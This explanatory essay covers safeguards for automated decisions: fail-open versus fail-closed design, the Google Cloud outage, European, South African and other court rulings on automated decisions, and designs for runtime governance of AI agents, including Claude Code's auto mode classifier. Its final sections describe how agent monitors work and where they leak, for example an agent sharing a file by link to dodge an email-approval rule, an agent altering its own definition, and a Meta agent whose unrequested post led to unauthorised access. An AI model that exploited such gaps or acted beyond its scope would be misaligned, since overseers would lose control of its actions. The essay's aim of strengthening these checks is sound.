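| Create a database with a blank password | Deny |
| Create a database with no password field at all | Deny |
| Delete a database | Allow |

Hurried programmers leave out the third test. Some programming languages treat blank and missing fields differently, so a rule that catches a blank field may let a missing one through or crash the engine. The last test shows a limit of testing, because its result is correct under this rule but would alarm anyone who assumed the rule protected databases in general.

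Engineers also have to decide what the enforcement point does when the policy engine doesn't respond. It can fail open, which lets every request through unchecked, or fail closed, which refuses them all. Suppose the policy engine is down for an hour in which a company receives a million requests, 1,000 of which break a rule. Failing closed wrongly refuses 999,000 permitted requests, while failing open lets 1,000 violations through. Failing closed is better only if the average violation does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongly refused request. That could easily be true of deleting customer records but not of exceeding a storage allowance. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to crash the policy engine before making a forbidden request.

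Exchanges faced the same choice on 24 August 2015. Some resumed trading after a halt before the new price bands had arrived, usually only a few milliseconds early, and 4,059 trades went through outside the bands. The 2017 change made exchanges fail closed, so they may not resume without bands, but they can calculate their own while they wait for the official ones.

### One blank record at Google Cloud

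On 12 June 2025 a fault in the software that checks requests caused a worldwide outage at Google's cloud business. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Ventrata, a software company whose web checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Service Control helps check that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service they may use. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check, whose code could not handle a blank field. Google installed the code region by region, as good practice recommends, but this did not reveal the fault because the code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared. Google had not put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on gradually.

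At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, Google added a policy with blank fields to the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. Without a working check, the system in effect failed closed, returning errors to customers' requests.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code included a "red button" to turn it off, which was ready to use about 25 minutes into the outage and had taken effect everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the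 crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some products took longer to recover, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) puts the whole incident at seven hours and 27 minutes.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that one broken check would no longer stop every request. Failing open is clearly right for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour, but it would be reckless for authorisation because it could let strangers read private data. Separating the functions therefore matters as much as making them fail open.

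Failing open can also cause trouble later. *Google Cloud MAJOR*, a copy of a Google report from July 2025, describes a network that lost contact with a control device and kept carrying traffic without it, as designed. Eleven minutes after engineers identified the fault, the network's layout changed. Traffic then took poor routes and congested some links, so customers' traffic slowed and some was dropped.

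In a similar outage on 27 February 2026, according to Google Cloud, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for its Gemini language models, and customers of every Gemini model on its Vertex AI service had higher error rates for almost two hours. Google listed mandatory validation during rollouts and better alerts as remedies. It did not promise to make this filter fail open, which would have meant running the models without it when it failed.

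### Whether another approval would help

The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found no evidence that requiring formal approval from outside the team for significant changes, for example from a senior manager or a change advisory board, went with a lower rate of failed changes. The report comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA recommends review by a teammate, supported by automated tests, rather than the extra signature that managers are tempted to require after failures like these.

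The 2.6 figure is less bad than it sounds because DORA rates performance partly by how often and how quickly a team releases software. An approval that takes weeks would lower a team's rating even if it prevented failures. The finding about failed changes is more relevant, but it is a correlation in survey answers. Organisations with fragile old systems may require more approvals because their changes fail so often, which could hide a real benefit of approval. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and these rates ignore severity, so Knight's disaster would count as one failed change.

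Knight's experience fits DORA's advice fairly well. The compliance department and the chief executive, who gave their approval from a distance, missed the problem. The SEC thought a second technician could have caught it by looking at the servers.

### Limiting the damage from a bad rule

Knight and Google both released their code in stages, but this prevented neither failure because no stage included the event that triggered the fault. At Knight that event was a customer order with the reused flag, and at Google it was a policy with blank fields. A staged rollout is useful only if each stage runs the new code on realistic cases, and the data that the code reads needs a staged rollout too. Google now says it will spread such data gradually, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. An urgent rule, such as one that blocks an attack in progress, will therefore also take longer to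 reach every region.

Engineers can test a new rule by running it on live requests and recording what it would have decided, while still enforcing the old rule. If the new rule would have refused 40% of yesterday's requests, someone has probably made a mistake. Such tests would catch many encoding errors, but they work less well for safeguards that interact. A trial of the price bands on an ordinary day in 2015 would have shown about 39 halts and little cause for concern. To find the problem, the exchanges would have had to simulate a crash with the market makers' own limits included.

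Since some bad rules will pass every test, a system also needs a limit on how far one error can spread. Google's blank record affected every region at once because they all read the same data. If the record had gone to one region first, most customers would never have noticed. For Knight, a natural limit was the dollar value of the router's unwanted positions. An automatic stop at $100 million would have halted the router after about 40 seconds, and at the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

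A manual stop is also necessary, but it can be slow. Google had built its button in advance and had engineers at work within two minutes, but the button still took 40 minutes to work everywhere. A stop that took 40 minutes would have spared Knight only the last five minutes of its losses, or roughly $50 million. Disconnecting one firm from the exchanges should be much quicker than changing software around the world, if staff know who may order it and don't try to repair the system first. Exchanges now offer brokers "kill switches" for this purpose, and in March 2026 the NYSE gave its floor brokers more control over theirs, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026).

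When a system runs at machine speed, an automatic limit has to act first, and a person can decide afterwards whether to lift it. That decision also needs to be quick. On 24 August 2015, some market makers that wanted to buy had to wait for someone to override their limits while prices fell.

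## What courts and regulators have required

An automatic stop can do more harm to a person than to a trading program. A driver starts losing income as soon as a program suspends their account, even if someone later lifts the suspension. Europe's main rule on automated decisions therefore generally requires a person to take part before a decision takes effect.

### The European rule against deciding by machine alone

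A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The European Union adopted a broader version of this rule in 1995, and since May 2018 it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually has neither kind of effect.

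The regulation allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The most important exception for governments is authorisation by law. Dutch law, for example, permits automated decisions that a public task requires, as long as they are not based on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). This allows computers to lawfully decide most Dutch child benefit applications. A legislature can therefore allow decisions without a caseworker if it authorises them by statute and provides suitable safeguards.

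Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program proposes. Human involvement must be more than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who confirms 200 suspensions with one click fails this test, while one who opens each driver's trip records and can restore the account probably passes.

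The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. If Article 22 only gave people a right to object, a company could automate every decision and review only the few that people complained about. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change this reading.

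### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

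In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* reports that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also noted that loan applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

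This closes a loophole in which one company supplies the answer and another supplies an employee to sign it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a benefits office buys from a contractor. But the court relied on the German judges' description of how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, and it did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Suppose one bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores, while another checks their payslips and refuses 600. The first bank draws strongly on the score. The second is harder to classify, and a third might check every payslip carefully and still refuse 980. An investigator would need to know what the staff looked at as well as how often they agreed with the score.

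The court sent the case back to judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law provided an exemption, according to Michalsons. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal.

### What a company has to explain

People can rarely contest a score without knowing what went into it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but companies and customers had disagreed about how much information that meant. The Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk.

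The court said the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula does not satisfy this duty. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that they scored 430, that the lender required 450, and that two years at the same address instead of six months would have added 30 points. The applicant could then check whether the lender had the right address.

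A company that considers its method a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, Rijo reports.

An explanation of this kind can expose a wrong address or an absurd rule. It is less useful when a program has learned thousands of small patterns, because a short explanation leaves most of them out. People also get it only after the decision, and only if they ask.

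### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR and not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. It was the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 if it flagged the drivers for suspected fraud or if their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

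The case began when a French human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the country's data protection regulator, in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, came from the same complaint but concerned information for drivers and transfers of data outside the EU.

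Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's report for Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The suspected fraud included taking detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the Dutch authority has not published a total.

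The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, so its size indicates little about how many drivers lost work. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, less than half of the 4% maximum. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. By October 2026, no court had given a final ruling.

The authority also did not need to show that the software had flagged anyone wrongly, because a driver who had inflated fares was entitled to the same human involvement as an innocent one. The case is therefore strong evidence of what the regulator thinks the law requires, but it does not show how often the software made mistakes.

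Uber's best argument may be that a company that sees a fraud in progress has a reason to stop it at once and investigate afterwards, as an exchange does when it halts trading. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". If the courts agree, a quick review after the suspension won't be enough unless one of the three exceptions applies. A platform could still withhold the fare for a suspicious trip and let the driver keep working until someone has reviewed the trip. That would prevent most of the loss from an inflated fare and be much less likely to count as a significant effect.

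### A risk model that the judges could not inspect

The Dutch system SyRI combined files from public bodies, drawing on up to 17 categories of data, to find people with a higher risk of benefits, allowance or tax fraud. A government inspectorate then sent risk reports about those people to participating agencies, which could investigate. SyRI itself did not stop anyone's benefits. Civil society groups sued, arguing that no human was meaningfully involved before the inspectorate sent a report. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, and that no agency could penalise someone based on a report alone.

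In February 2020, The Hague District Court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. The report could stay in the register for two years, the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person it existed. The court ruled under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires a fair balance between that right and the public interest. It did not decide whether the report amounted to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

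The state lost mainly because of its secrecy. It refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not tell whether SyRI was as simple as the state said. They held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and had no binding effect, according to the court's own summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. Privacy First, one of the groups behind the case, notes that the government did not appeal.

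The state had good reason to keep the model from the public. If a program looks for empty homes by their low water use, a cheat who knows this can leave a tap running. But this did not justify withholding the model from the judges, who had no other way to verify the state's account. The Court of Justice later required a procedure for trade secrets in which a judge sees the disputed material and decides what to release, and this would suit such a case. The court that ruled on SyRI did not decide whether the system flagged the right people. It also ruled against the law only in its existing form, so a government could try again with a system that courts can check.

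### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults without the means to support themselves. It now pays about 8 million people R370 a month. Under the rules that came before the High Court, people could apply only online. They filled in a questionnaire, and the social security agency then ran two automatic checks.

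The first check searched for the applicant in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register. The second used bank data on how much money had entered the applicant's account that month, and an applicant who had received more than R624 failed. If the two checks gave different results, the bank result was used. An applicant could appeal online but could not submit new evidence.

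Suppose a woman earns R400 a month selling vegetables, and her sister sends her R300 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check finds R700, so she fails, although she has only R400 to live on. She cannot explain the R300 on appeal because she did not mention it in her application. Robodebt also miscalculated people's income.

In January 2025, the High Court of South Africa ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. It held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes the sister's R300. It struck down the online-only rule, the ban on new evidence and the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them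 after losing the job or student aid that had put them there. The agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

The scale of the errors is less certain. The groups that brought the case cited a 2021 report which suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35%). That estimate was based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and nobody had rechecked a sample of rejections.

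The fall in recipients is also weaker evidence against the program than it looks, because it was mostly due to fewer people applying. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when stricter rules began, but applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate was 69% in both months. Some of those who did not apply could not get online, and others may have known they no longer qualified, since the income limit had also dropped from R595 to R350 (a later settlement raised it to R624).

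The National Treasury defended the bank check as the only reliable way to test the means of so many people, and said that without it the grant would in effect go to everyone. Judge Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but found that these served to cut spending by excluding people entitled to the grant. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for no more than 10.5 million.

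Twala called the bank check "fully automated", but based the ruling on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, which a clerk adding up deposits by hand would also have violated. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, writing for Wits University in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), concludes that automated decisions "are not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring. The ruling is less convincing on what should replace the checks. The groups had offered the court a milder option, in which the agency would ignore the bank results until it had fixed them. Twala instead struck down the provisions, which leaves the agency with only the applicants' own statements unless it designs a better test.

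The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The state warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, and the judges questioned whether online-only applications shut out people without phones or internet access. The court had not ruled by 25 November, as Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. An appeal normally suspends a South African court order, so almost two years after winning, the applicants have yet to benefit from most of the order. The government has put its plan for a permanent basic income on hold until the court rules.

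### Different duties in the EU, Britain and Australia

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can oversee them. This duty applies even when a person makes the final decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

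Article 14 of the EU AI Act would cover a learned risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal, where officials made the decisions. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic like Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

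The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits. Article 14 may therefore take effect later than originally planned.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by machine alone since 5 February 2026, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

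A British company may therefore automate a decision first and offer human review afterwards, while an EU company needs an exception before it can automate. The difference is smallest for contracts such as online loans, where the EU often allows automated decisions too. It is largest where people seldom complain. In the made-up fraud example, 796 of the wrongly penalised claimants did not appeal, and under the British rules a person might never review their cases.

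Australia has mostly chosen disclosure and better appeals. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer program, or with substantial help from one, and what personal information the programs use. The rule covers government agencies and many companies, but does not give people a right to a human decision. In 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt appeals and revived a council that can examine system-wide problems. That November, the government began consulting on a general law for automated decisions by agencies. Such a law would be closer to what the Royal Commission wanted.

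The table applies these laws to a benefits office whose program stops a payment without anyone looking at the case.

| Law | Effect on the benefits office |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | It needs a statute that authorises the decision and provides safeguards. |
| EU, AI Act, Article 14 | If the program is high-risk AI, staff must be able to override and stop it. |
| UK, 2025 Act | It may proceed if the claimant can get a person to intervene, with tighter limits on health data. |
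| Australia, privacy law | It must disclose this use of the program, but other laws decide whether the program may act alone. |

### When the required human is a formality

When a law requires a person to be involved in a decision, organisations have an incentive to meet that requirement as cheaply as possible. A platform could hire someone to confirm 1,500 suspensions in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, or one every 18 seconds. The drivers would still lose their income, and they might be worse off, because the company could now argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 did not apply. Green had a similar objection to human oversight policies.

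Defenders of these laws can answer that the word "meaningful" already rules out token reviews. A regulator can ask how long reviewers spend on a case, what they see and whether anyone has ever changed a result. California's privacy regulator has adopted such a test, which applies from 1 January 2027. Reviewers must know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling likewise depended on how lenders behaved in practice rather than on who formally made the decision. Having to pay even a mediocre reviewer for every case also discourages penalising people in bulk.

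Requiring meaningful human involvement addresses sham reviews, but not diligent reviewers who apply a bad rule. A process like Michigan's, where investigators had real authority but followed a faulty rule, might well meet that requirement. The South African court corrected the rule itself by deciding what counts as income, and its ruling would apply to every applicant if upheld on appeal.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. A regulator could test reviewers by having an organisation mix cases with known mistakes into their normal work. If the reviewers caught as few as Anthropic's testers did, the organisation would have trouble arguing that their involvement was meaningful.

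## How runtime governance of AI agents is designed to work

People who design controls for AI agents assume that nobody has time to review each case before the agent acts, whereas Europe's rule on automated decisions assumes that somebody does. They put a policy engine between the agent and anything it could change, and reserve human review for a small share of its actions. Most published designs are only proposals, and at least one has no prototype, but the auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code is in everyday use.

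### The case against reviewing every action

Agents act faster than people can review their actions. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* makes the usual claim that agents call tools and trigger other systems "in milliseconds", too fast for a weekly review. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a more realistic range of 100 milliseconds to several seconds per action, most of it spent waiting for the language model or the tool. Even an agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour. The volunteers who reviewed agents' requests for Hossain and colleagues needed about 33 seconds per request with the best screen, so one person would need more than 16 hours to review that hour's actions.

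The other argument is that a sequence of steps may violate a rule even if each step is permitted, as happened when an agent sent raw invoices to an approved auditor. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company.

Only the argument about speed applies specifically to human reviewers, because any check that ignores history, human or automated, will miss a bad sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees the context can exercise judgement that no encoded rule can replace. People can't review all 1,800 actions in time, but they could still review the ten that might do serious harm, provided the designer finds a way to identify those ten.

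The survey evidence usually cited with these arguments is weaker. Kaptein and colleagues cite a finding by the consultancy KPMG that 75% of leaders at large companies name security, compliance and auditability as their most critical requirements for agents. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) relies on IBM, EY and the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant, among others. Most of these firms sell security software or advice on AI. One of the figures, that intruders moved through a network in 27 seconds, concerns attackers rather than a company's own agents. Another is that organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of agents while actively monitoring only 47.1% of them. That may well be true, but none of the figures compares harm at companies that enforce rules automatically with harm at companies that rely on people.

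### Scoring an action by what came before it

Kaptein and colleagues treat an agent's work as an execution path, the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far on a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to the language model (whose output nobody can predict exactly), a call to an ordinary tool such as a database, or a handover to another agent, which then starts its own path.

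Before the next action takes effect, the policy engine applies each rule to it. Rule *j* is a function:

πⱼ(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a record covering all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule.

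The shared record, Σ, helps the engine catch violations that involve more than one agent. A bank, for example, has to keep the advisers who know about pending deals apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then hands a task to a trading agent, each may have stayed within its own permissions. The engine can still stop the handover, because Σ shows which side's data the first agent has read.

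Ordinary access control is a special case of the function, one that ignores *P*, Σ and the content of the action. It can stop an agent from ever sending email, but it can't start blocking email only once the agent has read something confidential. Instructions in a prompt, such as "never email customer data", are not a case of the function, because they make a bad action less likely but can't block one that the agent proposes anyway.

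Kaptein and colleagues require every rule to give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can rerun a decision months later. To avoid rereading a path of thousands of steps each time, the engine keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Some rules need only *A* and can run once before the task begins. One of them compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's current definition with the registered version, to detect whether someone, or the agent itself, has altered it.

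The engine then combines the results into one score:

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

The symbol ∏ means the engine multiplies together the terms for all the rules. If each πⱼ is the probability of breaking one rule, and the rules are independent, *v* is the probability of breaking at least one.

Suppose an agent is preparing a report for a supplier. It has read a file that the company labels 3 on a sensitivity scale of 0 to 5, and it has taken nine of its 100 permitted steps. It now proposes to email the report outside the company. When a person approves the email, the approval becomes the tenth step on the path.

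| Rule | Score without approval | Score once approval is on the path |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve before a high-risk agent acts externally | 1 | 0 |
| Sending data out is riskier after reading sensitive data (3 ÷ 5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A long task is riskier (steps ÷ 100) | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Combined score *v* | 1 | 0.64 |

The second figure is 1 − (1 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. The engine uses the score to decide whether to pass the action, steer the agent or block the action. To steer the agent, it pauses the task while it adds a hint, alerts someone or asks for approval. Blocking the action ends the task as a failure and reports the incident. Each organisation sets the score thresholds for these interventions.

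The organisation also sets a risk budget, *B*. It aims to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected total of their scores, each taken at the last step of a task, within *B*. A budget of 0.1 means it tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. The aim has to include useful work because an engine that blocked everything would always stay within budget.

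### Problems with a single score

The formula is exact only if the violations are independent. With two rules at 0.6 and 0.1, dependence makes little difference, because the true probability of breaking at least one rule must lie between 0.6, if every action that breaks the second rule also breaks the first, and 0.7, if no action can break both.

With many rules, the error can be large. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 combine to 0.64. But if all twenty react to the same thing, such as a customer's name in an attachment, the correct score is 0.05, and the engine may stop an email that has a 95% chance of being fine. Overlap like this is likely in a company where the privacy, security and legal departments each write a rule about customer data. Kaptein and colleagues first say the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of rules, but later correctly list this growth among their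 open problems. A company could reduce the problem by taking only the highest score from each group of overlapping rules before combining the groups.

A more basic difficulty is that the inputs are not probabilities. The 0.6 in the example is a sensitivity label divided by five. The step rule's 0.1 would use up an entire budget of 0.1, even though the agent has done nothing more than take ten steps. To turn such scores into probabilities, someone would have to label many real paths as violations or not, and Kaptein and colleagues say that enough labelled data does not yet exist.

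Taking the score at the last step can also hide an earlier violation. Suppose the engine allows the email at a score of 0.64, and the agent then finishes by saving a copy of the report internally. The rule about sensitive data returns 0 for an internal action, so the task ends with a score of 0.11, which is the score that counts against the budget.

The approval rule also has a gap because, as written, it checks only whether an approval appears somewhere on the path. Approval of a harmless message at step 4 would therefore satisfy the rule for the email at step 11. Tallam describes the reverse problem, in which a company requires approval for "sending external email" but the agent shares the file through a link instead. Tallam would require approval for the ability to send data outside, whatever command the agent uses. To close both gaps, the engine would also have to record what the person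 saw and check that the agent is sending the same thing to the same recipient.

Finally, the engine can't choose a response from a score of 1 alone. A missing approval and a breach of the bank's barrier both produce that score, but the engine should ask a manager about the first and refuse the second. *SARC* (2026), a rival proposal that describes itself as largely complementary, sorts rules into classes such as hard, soft and escalation, and a rule's class determines where in the system the check takes place. An engine that used the path-based function would need a similar classification.

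The paper by Kaptein and colleagues is conceptual and reports no results. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a Dutch company developing a product of this kind, which uses the scores to indicate severity.

### AGIL and the five planes

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's five-layer design, the Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer (AGIL), is meant to cover a whole organisation, including the AI tools that staff use without permission. Suppose an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot that the company hasn't approved. The discovery layer scans network traffic and browser extensions, recognises the chatbot from its pattern of use and adds it to an inventory. A second layer of classifiers scores the text for sensitive data and unusual behaviour. (The same layer would check a chatbot's answers for false statements and an agent's actions against its permitted scope.) An enforcement gateway then allows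 the text, removes the customers' names, blocks it or sends it to a person, with a target of 100 milliseconds for the whole process. The fourth layer logs the decision and links each entry to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. The fifth analyses the log and recommends changes to the rules.

Nobody has built a prototype of AGIL. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi instead asked whether the design could have stopped three real incidents. In one, an AI agent at Meta posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum in March 2026, setting off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they weren't authorized to see. They estimate that AGIL would have stopped the post in under a second. The estimate assumes that somebody had already defined such a post as outside the agent's scope, which is much easier to do after the incident.

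Tallam starts from the security systems that companies already have and groups them into four "planes": the network, which controls which computers can communicate; identity, which controls who holds which credentials; the endpoint, the machine on which a program runs; and data. Usually each plane makes its own decisions with only part of the information. Tallam adds a fifth, the reasoning plane, which makes every decision, while the other four only carry out those decisions and report back. The system combines their reports with the original decision in one signed record.

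Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back what the agent has done. In Tallam's example, an agent has to summarise a quarterly finance report. When it selects the tool for reading the report, the reasoning plane removes its power to write to external destinations for the rest of the session. It then changes the request so that personal details arrive as coded substitutes. The agent still finishes the summary, which a refusal would have prevented. Simply allowing the request would have left the agent able to leak the report.

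Tallam also deals with agents that delegate to other agents. An agent has only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain has. If a manager lets a planning agent read finance files but not send email, and the planning agent passes the job to a second agent that has email access from other work, the second agent can't send email for this job.

| | Path-based rules | AGIL | Five planes |
|---|---|---|---|
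| Decides | A policy engine, from the path and the shared record | A gateway, from classifiers' risk scores | The reasoning plane, from the agent's plan, the chain of delegation and the session so far |
| Enforces | Wherever the engine intercepts the action | At a gateway between AI systems and company resources | In network, identity, endpoint and data systems |
| Records | The inputs, score and decision at each step | Discoveries, scores, decisions and rule changes in a linked log | One signed record per decision, with four reports attached |
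| Built so far | A product in development | Nothing | The core of the policy engine, tested with simulated agents and planes |

An auditor could rerun one of Kaptein's rules and get the original answer. Doing the same with AGIL would require a company to keep every old version of its classifiers, since retraining changes their scores. Tallam's single decision point prevents four systems from contradicting each other, but a bad rule there affects all of them at once, as Google's blank record affected every region. Kaptein and colleagues, like Tallam, favour blocking agents' actions when the engine is unavailable, which could stop all of a large company's agents at the same time.

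Tallam acknowledges several gaps in the design. Few agent programs let outside software see a plan before the agent starts on it, although that is the best moment to catch a bad sequence of actions. No existing policy language can express everything the design needs. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be rolled back. If the reasoning plane escalates decisions to people too often and with too little context, they will approve them by reflex.

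### Claude Code's auto mode

Willison (2026) reported the launch of auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on 24 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default on every plan. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

Each action the agent proposes goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies usually decides the outcome. The user's own rules come first, and can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program to run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the later checks. Next, the software approves most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder, which developers can normally undo. It makes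 an exception for certain files, including those that hold its own settings. Most remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second language model that acts as a classifier.

As Anthropic first built it, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. This resembles sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer, except that the slower reviewer is also software. The second stage clears most of the harmless actions the filter flagged, but it also clears a few dangerous ones.

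The designers limited what the classifier sees. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval. It also doesn't see the commands' outputs, because an attacker could have planted text in a web page or file. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In Kaptein's terms, the classifier receives a path with the outputs removed. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier also omit file reads and searches, so they can't support the rule in the supplier example, which depends on the most sensitive file the agent has read. Auto mode instead checks whether the user authorised the email and whether the destination is trusted.

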